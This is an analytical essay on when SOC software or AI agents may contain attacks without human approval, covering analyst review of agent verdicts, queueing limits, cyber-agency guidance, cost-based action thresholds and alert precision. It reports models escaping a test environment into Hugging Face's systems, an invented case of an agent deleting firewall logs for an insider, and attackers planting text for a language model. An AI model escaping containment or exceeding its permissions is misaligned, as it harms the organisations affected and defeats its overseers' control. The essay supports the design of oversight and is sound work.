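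On this task, having analysts review every one of the agent's verdicts hardly reduced the number of missed attacks and roughly tripled the number of false alarms. With the reversed verdicts included, the agent alone would have missed 20% of the malicious emails and wrongly flagged 5% of the harmless ones. Analysts who saw its verdicts missed about 19% and wrongly flagged about 16%. Analysts without AI missed about 18% and wrongly flagged about 36%.

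Bono recommends letting the agent close the emails it considers harmless, since analysts usually agree with it. This would save a lot of time, but analysts caught just over half of the malicious emails the agent had marked harmless. Without that check, the share of missed malicious emails in these queues would have risen from 19% to 30%. The check's value depends on how often the agent wrongly closes an email. It would be worthless if the agent were right about every email, as it was before Bono changed its verdicts.

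Each analyst saw only one false all-clear, so the last row is based on about 26 errors among 56 people and nine among 52. The false all-clears also came late in the queue, among many harmless emails, which may have made analysts less careful. Bono could have tested this using the group that saw the emails in the same order without verdicts, but he doesn't report that group's error rates for these emails.

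Seeing the agent's verdicts did not make analysts significantly faster overall, though they spent 53% more time on malicious emails. Bono's main claim is that analysts with the agent find up to 6.5 times as many malicious emails per minute, but most of that gain comes from skipping emails the agent has cleared. In a separate benchmark reported by IT Brief UK, people with AI support resolved one scenario 45% faster and another 61% faster. The head of Dropzone AI, which sells such tools, welcomed the results.

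### A simulation of full review

Even a careful analyst sometimes rejects a correct warning. Aljumaily, Abed and Alseelawi (2026), in *Toward Responsible AI-Augmented Cyber Defense*, calculated what this would do to a whole system. In their model, software flags events, analysts review some of them at random, and the software acts on the rest without review:

final detection = D × (r × d + 1 − r)

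final false alarms = F × (r × f + 1 − r)

D is the share of attacks the software flags, and F is the share of harmless events it flags. Analysts review a share r of the flagged events. They confirm a share d of the real attacks they review and wrongly confirm a share f of the harmless ones. Aljumaily and colleagues assumed d is 0.90, f is 0.05, and 2% of events are attacks. The last two columns apply their results to 10,000 events, of which 200 are attacks.

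| Share of flagged events reviewed | Final detection | Final false alarms | Attacks acted on (of 200) | Harmless events acted on (of 9,800) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.984 | 0.143 | 197 | about 1,400 |
| 12% | 0.971 | 0.126 | 194 | about 1,230 |
| 25% | 0.959 | 0.109 | 192 | about 1,070 |
| All | 0.885 | 0.007 | 177 | about 70 |

Increasing human review from 12% to 100% cuts false alarms from 0.126 to 0.007 but lowers detection from 0.971 to 0.885. The drop in detection was not observed in real analysts; it follows from the assumption that they reject one real attack in ten, since 0.984 × 0.90 is about 0.885. In the model, analysts also cannot find attacks that the software missed, so any accuracy below 100% must reduce detection.

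Compared with no review, full review loses about 20 attacks and prevents about 1,330 wrongful responses, so it is the better choice unless a missed attack does more than about 67 times as much harm as a wrongful response. In Aljumaily and colleagues' formulas, detection and false alarms both change in a straight line as r rises. If each kind of mistake does a fixed amount of harm, the least harmful choice is therefore always no review or full review. The formulas don't support their conclusion that the best amount of review lies somewhere in between.

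The assumed accuracy may be too generous. Analysts in Bono's experiment confirmed 88% of the agent's correct "malicious" verdicts, close to the assumed 90%, but they also confirmed 54% of its wrong ones, far more than the assumed 5%. At those rates, full review would give a detection rate of 0.87 and a false alarm rate of 0.08, so it would only halve the false alarms. Judging emails is different from judging alerts about a laptop, but the comparison shows that the benefit of full review depends heavily on how often analysts confirm wrong verdicts, which nobody has measured in a SOC.

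The model also lets software act on every alert that people don't review. If a person must carry out every response, an alert that nobody reviews gets no response. A team that could review only a quarter of its alerts, chosen at random, would then respond to about 22% of attacks. The share of alerts that analysts can review may therefore matter more than their accuracy.

### When the queue outgrows the team

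A team of c analysts who need m minutes per alert can review 60 × c / m alerts an hour, so three analysts who need ten minutes per alert can review 18. Ten minutes is plausible for analysts with AI support. The Companion's three most frequent users had median ticket-closing times of 7.6, 9.9 and 20.6 minutes, including interruptions. One of them estimated that an ordinary ticket took about 15 minutes by hand, and at that speed three analysts could review only 12 an hour.

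If more than 18 alerts arrive an hour, the backlog keeps growing. At 20 an hour it grows by two alerts an hour, so after an eight-hour shift 16 alerts are waiting and a new one will wait about 53 minutes. But long waits begin before the team reaches its limit, because alerts arrive in bursts and some take longer to review than others. The table gives average waits, assuming that alerts arrive at random and review times vary randomly around ten minutes.

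| Alerts per hour | Share of time analysts are busy | Average wait before review |
|---|---|---|
| 12 | 67% | 4 minutes |
| 15 | 83% | 14 minutes |
| 17 | 94% | 54 minutes |
| 18 or more | 100% | Keeps growing |

At 17 alerts an hour the team can still keep up, but the average alert waits longer than the 29 minutes that intruders typically need to reach another machine. Analysts can take urgent alerts first, which helps if the software has ranked them correctly.

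Mohsin and colleagues cite a daily average of 4,484 alerts, or about 187 an hour. If each alert took ten minutes, a team would need more than 31 analysts on duty day and night. Supporters of human approval can answer that a person has to carry out the responses, not read every alert. But if software closed nine out of ten alerts by itself, about 19 an hour would remain, slightly more than three analysts could handle, and nobody would catch the threats it wrongly dismissed.

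Analysts under pressure also spend less time on each alert. Three people can keep up with 20 alerts an hour if they spend nine minutes on each, and with 60 if they spend three. Working faster clears the backlog, but analysts then skip much of the checking that justified having a person there.

### Making human review more reliable

The most obvious remedy is to send analysts fewer and better alerts. In the example, cutting alerts from 17 an hour to 12 would shorten the average wait from 54 minutes to four. Canale's simulation suggests that a team can do this without missing attacks, by giving less weight to rules that constantly fire on harmless machines. But suppressing alerts with a rule means ignoring future alerts without seeing them, so someone has to check from time to time what the rule hides.

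Singh and colleagues recommend showing analysts the evidence, such as the relevant log entries, without a verdict. The Companion's history suggests the form of the evidence matters too. At first the tool reported its look-ups as text, and analysts used it on only three tickets in about four weeks. One analyst insisted on repeating the look-ups by hand. The researchers then made the tool attach screenshots of the pages it had consulted, which its language model could not have invented. Over the last four weeks of the study, analysts used it on nearly half of the SOC's tickets, though other improvements and the analysts' shifts also affected that figure.

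A screenshot proves that the Companion looked something up, but not that the result is relevant. Among the verdicts that analysts reversed outright, the Companion made one clear error. It looked up a malware fingerprint that an alert had cited as background, then wrote as though the malware were on the computer. A genuine screenshot of that look-up would have made the mistake more convincing. On another ticket, the Companion invented a suspicious domain name, and the analyst found out only by asking where the name had come from.

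There is little direct evidence that hiding the verdict would prevent automation bias in a SOC. Bono's analysts saw the agent's verdict on the main screen and had to open a folder to see the email itself, so his experiment can't show how they would have done with the email on the main screen and the verdict in the folder. Chowdhury and Tanvir found that simulated analysts missed more attacks when they demanded too high a confidence score before escalating an alert. They also designed a study with real people but have not reported running it. Singh and colleagues cite research in other fields where delaying the AI's answer made people rely on it less, but with the risk that they ignored good advice.

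A team can measure how well its analysts review alerts by adding test cases to the queue. *SAIBERSOC* (2020) proposes injecting artificial attacks into a SOC's monitoring and checking how accurately analysts identify and investigate them. A team could also add false all-clears attributed to its AI agent. Test cases make attacks less rare, which may help analysts stay alert. But they take up review time, and a small number of them gives only a rough estimate. If an analyst catches 18 of 20 test attacks, her true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 68% to 99%.

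Supporters can also add a second reviewer, though the effect depends on whether both reviewers must agree. Suppose two analysts have the accuracy that Aljumaily and colleagues assumed and make their mistakes independently. If either can order a response, full review gives a detection rate of 0.97 and a false alarm rate of 0.014, a large improvement on one analyst. If both must agree, the detection rate drops to 0.80.

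However, two people who read the same misleading verdict are unlikely to judge independently. Even if they did, 21% of the malicious emails that the AI wrongly cleared would get past both of them (0.46 × 0.46), slightly more than the 17% that a single analyst misses without AI. The second reviewer therefore needs to read the records before seeing the agent's verdict or the first analyst's opinion. Reviewing everything twice would also cut the three-person team's capacity from 18 alerts an hour to nine, so the team could do this only for a few decisions, such as whether to cut off the file server.

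## The view that the limit should depend on the consequences

People who want the limit to depend on consequences would let software act by itself when a mistake would do little harm and be easy to reverse, such as when isolating the accounts laptop from the network. They would require a person's approval for everything else. Most official advice is close to this view, though government agencies are warier of AI agents than of fixed playbooks.

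### What the cyber agencies advise

In its May 2026 guidance on AI in cyber defence, the Australian Signals Directorate's Australian Cyber Security Centre (ASD's ACSC, 2026) recommends limiting autonomous actions to those that are "narrowly scoped, preapproved and reversible". Isolating the accounts laptop could meet all three conditions if the software may isolate only ordinary laptops, a person has agreed in advance when it may do so, and an analyst can reconnect the machine.

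The same guidance also recommends a human in the loop for "high impact or state-changing actions". Taken literally, that includes isolating a laptop, so software could do little by itself except read. The two recommendations are compatible only if a person may approve a whole class of actions beforehand. ASD's ACSC probably means this, because it expects AI to run several playbooks at once "at machine speed" while people oversee the high-impact decisions. In uncertain cases, it wants AI to propose containment for a person to review. It also wants a person to approve destructive or irreversible recovery steps, such as rolling back data.

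In earlier advice on SOAR, the Australian Signals Directorate accepts that automated playbooks can match the speed of automated attacks, but considers SOAR usually unsuitable for organisations with a new SIEM or no experienced security team. A company that has just begun to build its baseline should therefore probably not automate even isolating laptops.

The agencies are stricter about AI agents. *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), which ASD's ACSC wrote with five agencies from the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom, advises organisations to use agents only for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks. A SOC could follow this advice by letting a playbook isolate any laptop with known malware, while an agent that chooses its own responses only makes recommendations.

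An invented scenario in the guide illustrates the reason for this caution. An organisation gives an agent broad permission to change files so that it can install security updates. An insider asks it to apply an update and "clean up the firewall logs". The agent does both, because its permissions allow it to delete the logs and nothing checks whether the insider is allowed to request that.

Denying the agent permission to delete logs would have stopped it, while a written instruction might not have. Similarly, an agent without credentials for the file server can't disconnect it, whatever an attacker has written in the records the agent reads. ASD's ACSC and its partners recommend issuing credentials for high-impact actions only when they are needed, so a SOC could require an analyst's approval before releasing them. They also recommend checking permissions at every request, since a check made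 only at start-up can become out of date.

They also suggest tiers of approval. Several agents would have to agree on a moderate-stakes action, and a high-stakes action would need a person's approval as well. Agreement between agents may add little protection if they use the same model and read the same records. In Tsegai and colleagues' test, GPT-4.1's reviews of its own verdicts did more harm than good.

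ASD (2026) repeated much of this advice in July 2026 after an OpenAI test went wrong. OpenAI had tested several models on a cyber skills benchmark with the usual safeguards switched off. To get the solution, the models escaped the test environment through a previously unknown flaw and entered the systems of Hugging Face, a platform that AI researchers use. ASD still expects agents to be very useful to defenders, but it wants their autonomy to grow only as confidence and assurance improve, and it wants organisations to be able to halt them.

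### Who decides which actions are high-impact

ASD's ACSC and its partners want designers or operators, not the agent, to decide when the system needs a person's approval, and to classify each action by its potential impact, likelihood and reversibility. The agencies' examples of actions that need a person include resetting a system, sending data out of the network and deleting critical records. An agent's request to delete logs should wait until a person has reviewed it. Each organisation has to draw up its own list of such actions.

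For SOAR, the Australian Signals Directorate suggests who should take part:

- security staff choose which parts of a response to automate;
- platform engineers design the automation;
- developers work out how it would affect the organisation's own software;
- lawyers or compliance staff look for regulatory consequences.

When a company rates the consequences of cutting off a system or account, it should include the people who would lose access. Security staff may rate the payroll user's account as ordinary because it has few technical privileges, while the head of accounts knows that only that user can release the salaries.

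The phrase "designers or operators" also allows the vendor to decide. Microsoft chose which actions Defender takes automatically, and its customers can only make exceptions. A company that never reviews these settings has accepted the vendor's judgement of which actions are high-impact, even though the vendor has never seen the company's network.

### Industrial control and the NIST draft

The agencies are especially cautious about operational technology, the computers that control physical equipment such as pumps and power lines. CISA's *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025), written with eight other agencies, covers all AI in these systems, including security tools. CISA advises operators to limit AI's active control of equipment when no human is involved, because a problem can escalate before anyone notices it. AI may also respond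 too slowly for equipment with strict timing.

A passive system that only reads sensor data and recommends maintenance is easier to accommodate, because engineers can put its recommendations through the plant's usual procedure for approving changes. CISA prefers plants to send data out to an AI system without giving it a standing connection into the control network. A tool that only receives data can't stop a pump, even if it reports an attack with high confidence. Where AI does control a process, CISA wants a failsafe that returns the process to conventional automation or manual operation.

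CISA also argues that human involvement keeps operators trained. People who have let software make every decision for two years may not know what to do when it fails. The same could happen to analysts who no longer isolate machines themselves, so a SOC that automates isolation should still have its analysts practise doing it by hand.

NIST has so far published only a preliminary draft on AI in cybersecurity, the *Cybersecurity Framework Profile for Artificial Intelligence (Cyber AI Profile)*. In it, Megas, Cuthill and colleagues (2025) include automated lock-down among the ways AI could help with incidents. They also advise that people review AI's defensive actions and that incident reports mention those actions. Since a review can follow an action, this advice suits a human on the loop as well as one in the loop. The project page, now called *Cyber SI Profile* (for "super intelligence"),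 lists the draft as still under review.

### Advice and binding law

All of this is advice. ASD's ACSC and its partners say their guide is general material and not legal advice, and Megas and colleagues say the framework behind their draft is voluntary. A company that lets an agent cut off its file server may be ignoring the agencies' advice, but that alone breaks no law. The advice can become binding if a regulator adopts it or a customer writes it into a contract. Industry safety rules may also apply, and CISA warns that AI systems may not meet the standards required for critical infrastructure.

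The European Union's AI Act is binding and requires human oversight of the systems it classes as high-risk. The people overseeing such a system must be able to understand its limits, stay aware of automation bias, override its output and stop it. The version adopted in 2024 classes safety components of critical infrastructure as high-risk, but one recital, an introductory paragraph that guides interpretation, excludes components intended solely for cybersecurity.

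The Act's oversight duties therefore probably don't apply to an ordinary EDR or SOAR product. They could apply if the product also served a purpose on the Act's high-risk list, such as monitoring and evaluating workers. For example, an employer might use records of unusual logins to evaluate its staff as well as to find intruders.

### A rule for when to act

The agencies don't put a figure on how sure software should be before it acts. The threshold used earlier for isolating a laptop can supply one for any action. As before, p is the probability of a real attack and C the cost of a wrong action, while B (W in the earlier formula) is the damage avoided by acting now instead of waiting for a person. Acting at once is worthwhile if its expected benefit, pB, exceeds its expected cost, (1 − p)C, which means that

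p > C / (B + C)

The table applies this to several actions, with invented figures. The critical server is one that takes all the company's orders.

| Action | Cost if wrong (C) | Damage avoided by acting now (B) | Act without approval if p is above |
|---|---|---|---|
| Isolate the laptop | $200 | $20,000 | 1% |
| Disable the user's account on an ordinary day | $2,000 | $20,000 | 9% |
| Disable it two hours before the salary deadline | $60,000 | $20,000 | 75% |
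| Cut off the critical server | $500,000 | $50,000 | 91% |
| Cut it off while an attacker is encrypting its data | $500,000 | $5,000,000 | 9% |

Software that is 50% sure of an attack should isolate a laptop at once but wait for approval before cutting off a server. The same action can also require very different levels of certainty at different times. Software that followed a fixed rule, acting automatically on accounts but needing approval for servers, would disable a user's account just before the salary deadline and wait for a person while an attacker encrypted the order records on a server.

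The rule assumes that the person will eventually decide correctly. The threshold is lower if she sometimes makes mistakes. When she might refuse to contain a real attack, waiting does more harm than B alone, and when she might approve a wrongful action, waiting prevents only part of C. For example, if she would approve half of the wrongful requests to cut off the server, waiting saves only $250,000 on average when there is no attack, and the threshold falls from 91% to 83%.

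### What makes an action reversible

A command may be reversible even if its consequences are not. An analyst can reconnect an isolated laptop with one click, but that doesn't undo a deadline the bank missed while the laptop was offline. Isolating the laptop also alerts an attacker that the defenders have noticed, which can't be undone either.

Being able to undo an action reduces C only if somebody notices the mistake. Suppose each hour without the order server costs $10,000. The $500,000 in the table then represents a 50-hour outage, perhaps over a long weekend. If someone notices the mistake and restores the server within an hour, C falls to $10,000 and the threshold drops from 91% to 17%.

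That doesn't necessarily justify cutting off the server automatically whenever staff are on duty. If someone can restore it within an hour, someone can probably also approve the action within an hour, so B is smaller too. Reversibility helps most when undoing a mistake is easier than judging the alert. For example, a user whose laptop has lost its connection will usually phone the help desk within minutes, whereas an analyst might need an hour to decide whether the original alert was real.

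### Where the rule fails, and the usual remedies

#### Poorly known probabilities

The rule needs a reliable value for p, which detectors seldom provide. CISA advises operators of industrial systems to compare a detector's false positives with the base rate of true positives. Attackers can also raise or lower p by imitating suspicious activity or planting text for a language model to read.

An error in p matters little for the laptop, because isolating it would be worthwhile whether p was 20% or 90%. For the critical server, a team has to know whether p is 85% or 95%, and few teams can. The rule is therefore most dependable for actions that cause little disruption. When an action is more disruptive and the score is doubtful, it is sensible to ask a person to look for better evidence.

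#### Many mistakes at once

The rule applies to each action separately, but software often repeats a mistake. If a vendor releases a faulty detection rule, every laptop with a certain harmless program may look infected in the same minute.

Suppose this happens to 2,000 laptops. At $200 each (four hours of lost work at $50 an hour), the loss would be $400,000. But if the help desk can reconnect only 40 laptops an hour, the last user waits 50 working hours and the average user about 25. That raises the loss to about $2.5 million, more than six times as much.

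The remedy is a cap on the number of actions. If the software must call an analyst after isolating 20 laptops in an hour, a faulty rule costs about $4,000 before anyone looks at it. ASD's ACSC and its partners recommend a similar limit on an agent's use of resources, which interrupts long-running tasks. A cap on containment applies the same idea to the agent's effects on other people.

#### Harm without an agreed price

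A hospital can estimate what an hour without its billing system costs, but it has no agreed figure for an hour without the system that shows nurses which drugs a patient is taking. If it enters too small a number for C, the formula will recommend cutting that system off. The usual remedy is to exclude such systems from the calculation and put them on a protected list, so that the software can't touch them without approval. ASD's ACSC and its partners recommend deny lists that agents cannot override.

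Leaving an infected drug system running can also hurt patients, so each protected system needs someone available at any hour to decide whether to take it offline. The list of protected systems has to stay short. Departments tend to think their own servers are essential, and if all of those servers are protected, the software can isolate very few machines.

#### Small actions that add up

An agent could isolate one laptop after another, each time for a good enough reason, until nobody in the accounts department can work. Blocks on outside addresses can also accumulate. If software wrongly blocks ten a day and nobody reviews them, 3,650 harmless addresses will be unreachable after a year, and some of them will probably belong to customers.

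Automatic expiry keeps wrongful blocks from accumulating. If each block ends after a day unless an analyst renews it, only about ten wrongful blocks are active at any time. The agencies' guide recommends expiry timers for permissions that agents pass to one another, and the same method works for containment. But expiry can also release a real threat, so a team should use it more cautiously for infected laptops than for blocked addresses. For a laptop, the timer could alert a second analyst instead of reconnecting the machine.

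Expiry doesn't help if an agent isolates a whole department in one afternoon. To prevent that, a team needs a cap for each department as well as one for the whole network.

#### A way to stop everything

The remaining remedy is a stop control, which halts all automatic actions at once. ASD's ACSC and its partners recommend live monitoring and a way to interrupt an agent during a task, but warn that agents can work faster than people can monitor them. If software isolates one laptop a second and an analyst takes two minutes to notice and stop it, 120 laptops will be offline by then, compared with 20 under the cap.

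The agent should have no access to the stop control. The agencies want to bar agents from changing their own privileges or writing to logs. A team that stops an agent also needs those logs to find out which actions to reverse.

### The responses to the laptop

The table applies these ideas to the accounts laptop. It covers only the company's own network, because interfering with the outside machine raises different legal and ethical questions.

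| Response | Harm if there is no attack | Reversibility | Who acts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search the records and look up the outside address | A wasted search | Nothing to undo | Software |
| Block the outside address at the company's firewall | Staff can't reach it, and it may belong to a new supplier | Easy to undo, and expires after a day | Software, up to a cap |
| Isolate the laptop | One person can't work on it | Easy to undo once the user calls | Software, up to a cap, with a review within the hour |
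| Make the file server refuse the laptop and the account | One person can't open shared files | Easy to undo | Software, up to a cap |
| Disable the account | The user loses email, payroll and everything else the account opens | Easy to restore the account, but not to recover from a missed deadline | An analyst, after checking with the user or the department |
| Cut off the file server | The whole department stops | Quick to reconnect, but staff may lose work | An analyst, together with the head of accounts |
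| Erase the laptop and reinstall its software | Local files and evidence disappear | Irreversible without a copy | An analyst, after copying the evidence |

A company can add exceptions to the normal arrangement in the table. If software detects that the file server's contents are being encrypted, it could cut off the server at once, as the rule recommends for the order server. If the laptop controls a machine in the warehouse, it belongs on the protected list even though it looks like any other.

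Software could take the first four steps within minutes. They would stop the attacker from using the laptop or reaching the file server with the stolen account, but would leave the account's email open. An analyst would only have to decide whether that risk justifies locking the user out completely.

### Objections from people who want speed

Supporters of automatic containment can point out that attackers most want to reach the most important systems. If those systems always need approval, the software has to wait where an attack would do the most damage. The rule partly answers this objection because B also rises with the system's importance, and may rise more than C during an attack. A team can also often protect an important server with a smaller action, such as blocking one account while everyone else keeps working.

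Approval also fails if nobody is there to give it, and Sophos found that criminals deploy most ransomware outside business hours. A company therefore has to decide in advance what the software does when nobody answers. For example, the software could ask for permission to disable the account, wait ten minutes, and then end the account's open sessions and require a new login with a code from the user's phone. This would delay an innocent user by a minute and lock out an attacker who had only the password. If a protected system has no such smaller action, the company has to pay someone to be on call or accept the delay.

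Caps are a more serious problem. A fast-spreading infection and a faulty detection rule can both produce 200 alerts in a few minutes. If the infection is real, a cap of 20 disconnections would leave 180 infected laptops connected. Raising the cap to 200 would contain the infection but also let a faulty rule disconnect 200 healthy machines. The software can reduce the harm by presenting the remaining laptops to the analyst as one decision, with the evidence they have in common. The cap could also be higher for evidence that a faulty rule is unlikely to produce, such as files being encrypted. Even so, any cap low enough to limit mistakes will sometimes slow the response to a real outbreak.

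### Objections from people who want a person to decide

People who want a person to carry out every response can object that a committee approving responses in advance can't foresee every situation. It might approve automatic isolation of laptops in March, and in June the software might isolate a laptop that holds the only copy of a contract due that afternoon. The committee can reduce such mistakes by letting departments exempt a machine from isolation for a day and by having the software message the user before it acts, but it can't eliminate them. Supporters of automation argue that these mistakes will do less harm than the attacks that spread while isolation waits for a person's approval. A company should check its own records to see whether that is true.

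Approval might also become a formality. ASD's ACSC lists oversight fatigue among the risks of AI, and the analysts in Bono's experiment approved many of the agent's wrong verdicts. A limit based on consequences at least reduces the number of requests. If software handles the laptops, the analysts have more time for the few requests about accounts and servers. But they also get less practice, so they may trust the software too much on the decisions where its mistakes do the most harm.

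Another worry is that the limit will keep moving without anyone deciding that it should. A team pleased with automatic isolation may next let the software disable accounts, then cut off servers. ASD's ACSC and its partners recommend expanding an agent's autonomy step by step and reducing it again after failures. They don't specify how much evidence each step needs, but the decision rule can help determine that.

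Isolating a laptop is worthwhile if more than about 1% of such alerts are real. A team can confirm that by reviewing a few hundred isolations at most. Cutting off the critical server is worthwhile only if more than 91% are real, and a team would need about 32 correct recommendations in a row to be 95% confident of that. A company that faced this decision once a year would need 32 years, and by then the software, the network and the attackers would have changed. It could collect cases faster in exercises, but staged attacks are usually easier to recognise than real ones.

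## How often an identified threat is real

The rule for acting without approval depends on p, the probability that the software has found a real attack. The other two views also depend on it. Letting software contain attacks without waiting for approval does little harm if nearly all its findings are real, and an analyst who must approve every response can do so carefully only if most of the alerts in her queue are real.

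The average of p over all of a detector's alerts is the detector's precision. Precision depends on both how good the detector is and how rare attacks are, so a very accurate detector can still be wrong almost every time it raises an alert.

### The arithmetic of rare attacks

Suppose a company records a million events a day, of which 10 are malicious. Its detector catches 99% of the malicious events and wrongly flags 0.1% of the rest. On an average day it flags 9.9 malicious events and about 1,000 harmless ones (0.001 × 999,990), so its precision is 9.9 / 1,009.9, or about 1%.

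Bayes' rule gives the general formula. If b is the base rate, d the share of malicious events the detector catches and f its false positive rate, then

precision = (b × d) / (b × d + (1 − b) × f)

The numerator is the share of all events that are both malicious and flagged, and the denominator is the share that are flagged for any reason. Because b is only 0.00001, false alarms far outnumber real ones unless f is also tiny.

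Catching more attacks barely changes the result. A detector that caught all 10 malicious events would still have a precision of about 1%. Reducing false positives helps far more:

| Harmless events wrongly flagged | False alarms a day | Precision |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 10,000 | 0.1% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1,000 | 1% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 100 | 9% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 10 | 50% |
| 1 in a million | 1 | 91% |
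| 1 in ten million | 0.1 | 99% |

For 99% precision, the detector can raise only one false alarm every ten days.

*The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (Axelsson, 1999) examines how intrusion detection is affected by the base-rate fallacy, the common mistake of ignoring how rare something is when interpreting a test for it. Axelsson imagined a site with a few dozen workstations, a million log records a day and two intrusions, each of which left traces in ten records. He assumed these numbers because he had little data on how often intrusions occurred. Even a detector that missed nothing would need a false positive rate of about 1 in 100,000 for two-thirds of its alarms to be real, and he doubted that detectors could achieve this.

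The journal version, Axelsson's *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (2000), considers how many false alarms a person would tolerate. Nobody had tested this in computer security, so Axelsson turned to research on power stations, paper mills and ships. That research suggested that most operators would lose faith in a system well before half of its alarms were false.

A study's assumed base rate can therefore determine its result. Aljumaily and colleagues assumed that 2% of events are attacks, and about 72% of the responses in their model are justified with full human review. If only 10 events in a million were attacks, about 1 in 800 responses would be justified with the same software and analysts.

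Because attacks are rare, it is also easy to overrate software that closes alerts. Tsegai and colleagues report negative predictive value, the share of dismissed alerts that really are harmless, but warn against reading such measures separately. In the example above, software that dismissed every event would be right 99.999% of the time but miss every attack.

### What security teams find in their queues

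For *99% False Positives* (2022), Alahmadi, Axon and Martinovic surveyed 20 security practitioners and interviewed 21 from seven SOCs. The title's figure comes from one analyst's remark that 99% of the team's alarms were false positives. *CORTEX* later cited it as a false positive rate found by empirical studies, but nobody had measured it. It also describes the share of alarms that are false, whereas a false positive rate is the share of harmless events that raise an alarm. In the example, 99% of the detector's alarms are false, but its false positive rate is only 0.1%.

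Other estimates vary widely. One person in the Oxford researchers' survey said one in 100 investigated alerts was a real threat, and another said 50 in 200. *CORTEX* also cites industry reports in which 40 to 45% of alerts were false positives.

Part of the disagreement is about what counts as false. The interviewees distinguished false alarms, where the detector misfires, from benign triggers, where it correctly finds what it was built to find but the activity is harmless. For example, a rule that detects outdated versions of Java produces a benign trigger at a company that keeps an old version for good reasons. A false alarm occurred at a shop that sold a piece of furniture called a drop table, where every sale set off an alert because "drop table" is also a database command that attackers use. A vendor can fix the furniture alert by writing a better rule, but only someone who knows the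 company can explain why it still runs the old Java. Alahmadi and colleagues found that analysts attributed most false positives to benign triggers.

#### Three answers from one set of alerts

In *True Attacks, Attack Attempts, or Benign Triggers?* (2024), Yang, Chen and colleagues measured how often identified threats were real at the National Center for Supercomputing Applications, a research facility in Illinois. They counted 14.4 million alerts that the centre's network monitoring produced between December 2020 and July 2022, and worked with its analysts to explain them. The paper's public record lists the US National Science Foundation as sponsor.

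| Cause of the alert | Share of alerts |
|---|---|
| Successful attack | 0.01% |
| Failed attack attempt | 27.37% |
| Benign trigger | 48.91% |
| Unknown | 23.72% |

The precision of these alerts is 0.01% if only successful attacks count as real, 27% if failed attempts also count, and 76% if an alert counts whenever the detector detected what it was designed to detect. Each definition is defensible for some purpose. A team deciding whether to isolate a laptop should exclude benign triggers, which are correct detections of harmless activity, because isolating the laptop would interrupt harmless work.

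The 0.01% figure also depends heavily on how many alerts each attack triggers. It consists of 1,114 alerts from three attacks, and 1,101 of those alerts came from a single intruder, who took over a database server and used it to scan other machines and guess passwords. If that intruder had triggered only a few alerts, the share could have been nearly a hundred times smaller with the same number of attacks. Of 11 successful attacks between 2018 and 2022, four could not be detected from the alerts.

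The centre is unusual because researchers anywhere in the world may connect to parts of its network, which makes attackers harder to pick out. The figures also leave out alerts from endpoint detection and response (EDR) software, which might be more precise.

#### Newer figures

A more recent measurement comes from Uber, which built a system to watch the AI agents its employees use. *ADR* (Li, Hu and colleagues, 2026) reports the company's own data on the agent sessions that the system sent to analysts. About 34% were real threats, 17% were correctly flagged but not malicious, and 49% were false alarms.

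The same system raised no false alarms on 260 harmless tasks in a benchmark. This is consistent with the figures from daily use, because a system with a false positive rate of up to about 1.1% could plausibly get a perfect result on so few tasks. This one processes more than 10,000 sessions a day, so that rate would produce over 100 false alarms daily.

Benchmarks can also mislead because attacks make up far too large a share of their alerts. In *SIR-Bench* (2026), an agent caught 97.1% of 475 real incidents and wrongly escalated 85 of 319 harmless alerts, so about 84% of the alerts it escalated were real. If only one alert in 100 were real, that share would be less than 4%.

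A team can't safely use another team's figure either. *From Hype to ROI* (2026) notes that daily alert volumes differ by orders of magnitude between SOCs and that no standard benchmark exists. It puts the median organisation at roughly 100 alerts a day, while the supercomputing centre had about 25,000.

Low precision can make a team lose trust in automated responses as well as in alerts. Alahmadi and colleagues recount the 2013 breach at the US retailer Target, which had recently installed a $1.6 million malware detector. The detector raised an alarm, one SOC passed it to another, and nobody acted. The product could have deleted the malicious file automatically, but Target's security staff had turned that feature off. Alahmadi and colleagues say this was not unusual, because most SOCs had come to distrust automatic decisions after seeing false positives.

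### Raising precision by combining signals

A team can raise precision by adding exceptions to its detection rules, such as ignoring the word "table" in a furniture shop's orders. But an exception can also hide attacks until somebody removes it, and *The Exclusion Ratchet* (2026) finds that such exceptions accumulate and persist in collections of rules.

Joining independent signals can achieve much more. Bayes' rule is easier to use here in terms of odds:

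odds of an attack after an alert = odds before × (d / f)

With the detector from the example, d / f is 0.99 / 0.001, or 990. The odds that a random event is malicious are 1 to 99,999. An alert raises them to about 1 to 101, which is the 1% precision found earlier. If a second detector is equally good and makes its mistakes independently, its alert on the same event multiplies the odds by 990 again, to nearly 10 to 1. Precision rises to 91%, and both detectors flag the same harmless event only about once a day.

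That gain disappears if something harmless sets off both detectors. Suppose the IT department installs a new remote-support program overnight. It starts an unfamiliar tool on each laptop and contacts an unfamiliar outside address, so one detector flags the tool and the other flags the address. The table shows precision as such shared causes become more common, with the detectors still catching attacks independently.

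| Share of the first detector's false alarms that also set off the second | Joint false alarms a day | Precision |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% (independent) | 1 | 91% |
| 1% | 10 | 50% |
| 10% | 100 | 9% |
| 100% | 1,000 | 1% |

A third detector would add little if the remote-support program triggered it too. The noisy-OR formula that Canale used to combine signals would then overstate the risk, because it assumes the signals are independent.

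Shared causes are common on real networks. The supercomputing centre hired outside companies to test its security, and the tests produced 2.7 million alerts of several types, including address scans, port scans and searches for known flaws. Software that treated each type as independent evidence would have rated an attack as almost certain, although all the alerts came from authorised tests. Checking the alerts against a list of authorised testers would have been more useful than adding another detector.

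Requiring two signals also means missing more attacks. If two detectors each catch 70% of attacks independently, both will catch the same attack only 49% of the time. Similarly, when a language model reviewed Canale's alerts, their precision rose from 57% to roughly 85 to 90%, but the model also closed many alerts about real attacks. The model's mistakes are also unlikely to be fully independent of the detectors' mistakes, because it reads records from the same systems.

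Waiting can also bring more evidence, but it gives the attacker more time. *Intrusion-Detection Policies for IT Security Breaches* (2008) proposes rules for how long to wait before responding to a signal, because a single signal may mean little when so few users are attackers.

### What Microsoft's 99% means

Microsoft says Defender isolates a device only when it reaches a high-confidence verdict, "a threshold maintained at 99% precision". This figure covers only verdicts that lead to an action, so it isn't comparable with the supercomputing centre's 0.01%, which covers raw alerts. Defender also combines several signals before it acts, which makes the claim more plausible than the arithmetic for single events would suggest.

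If one isolation in a hundred is wrong, a small company with five isolations a year would average one mistake every 20 years. Across 100,000 isolations, about 1,000 innocent users would lose their connection.

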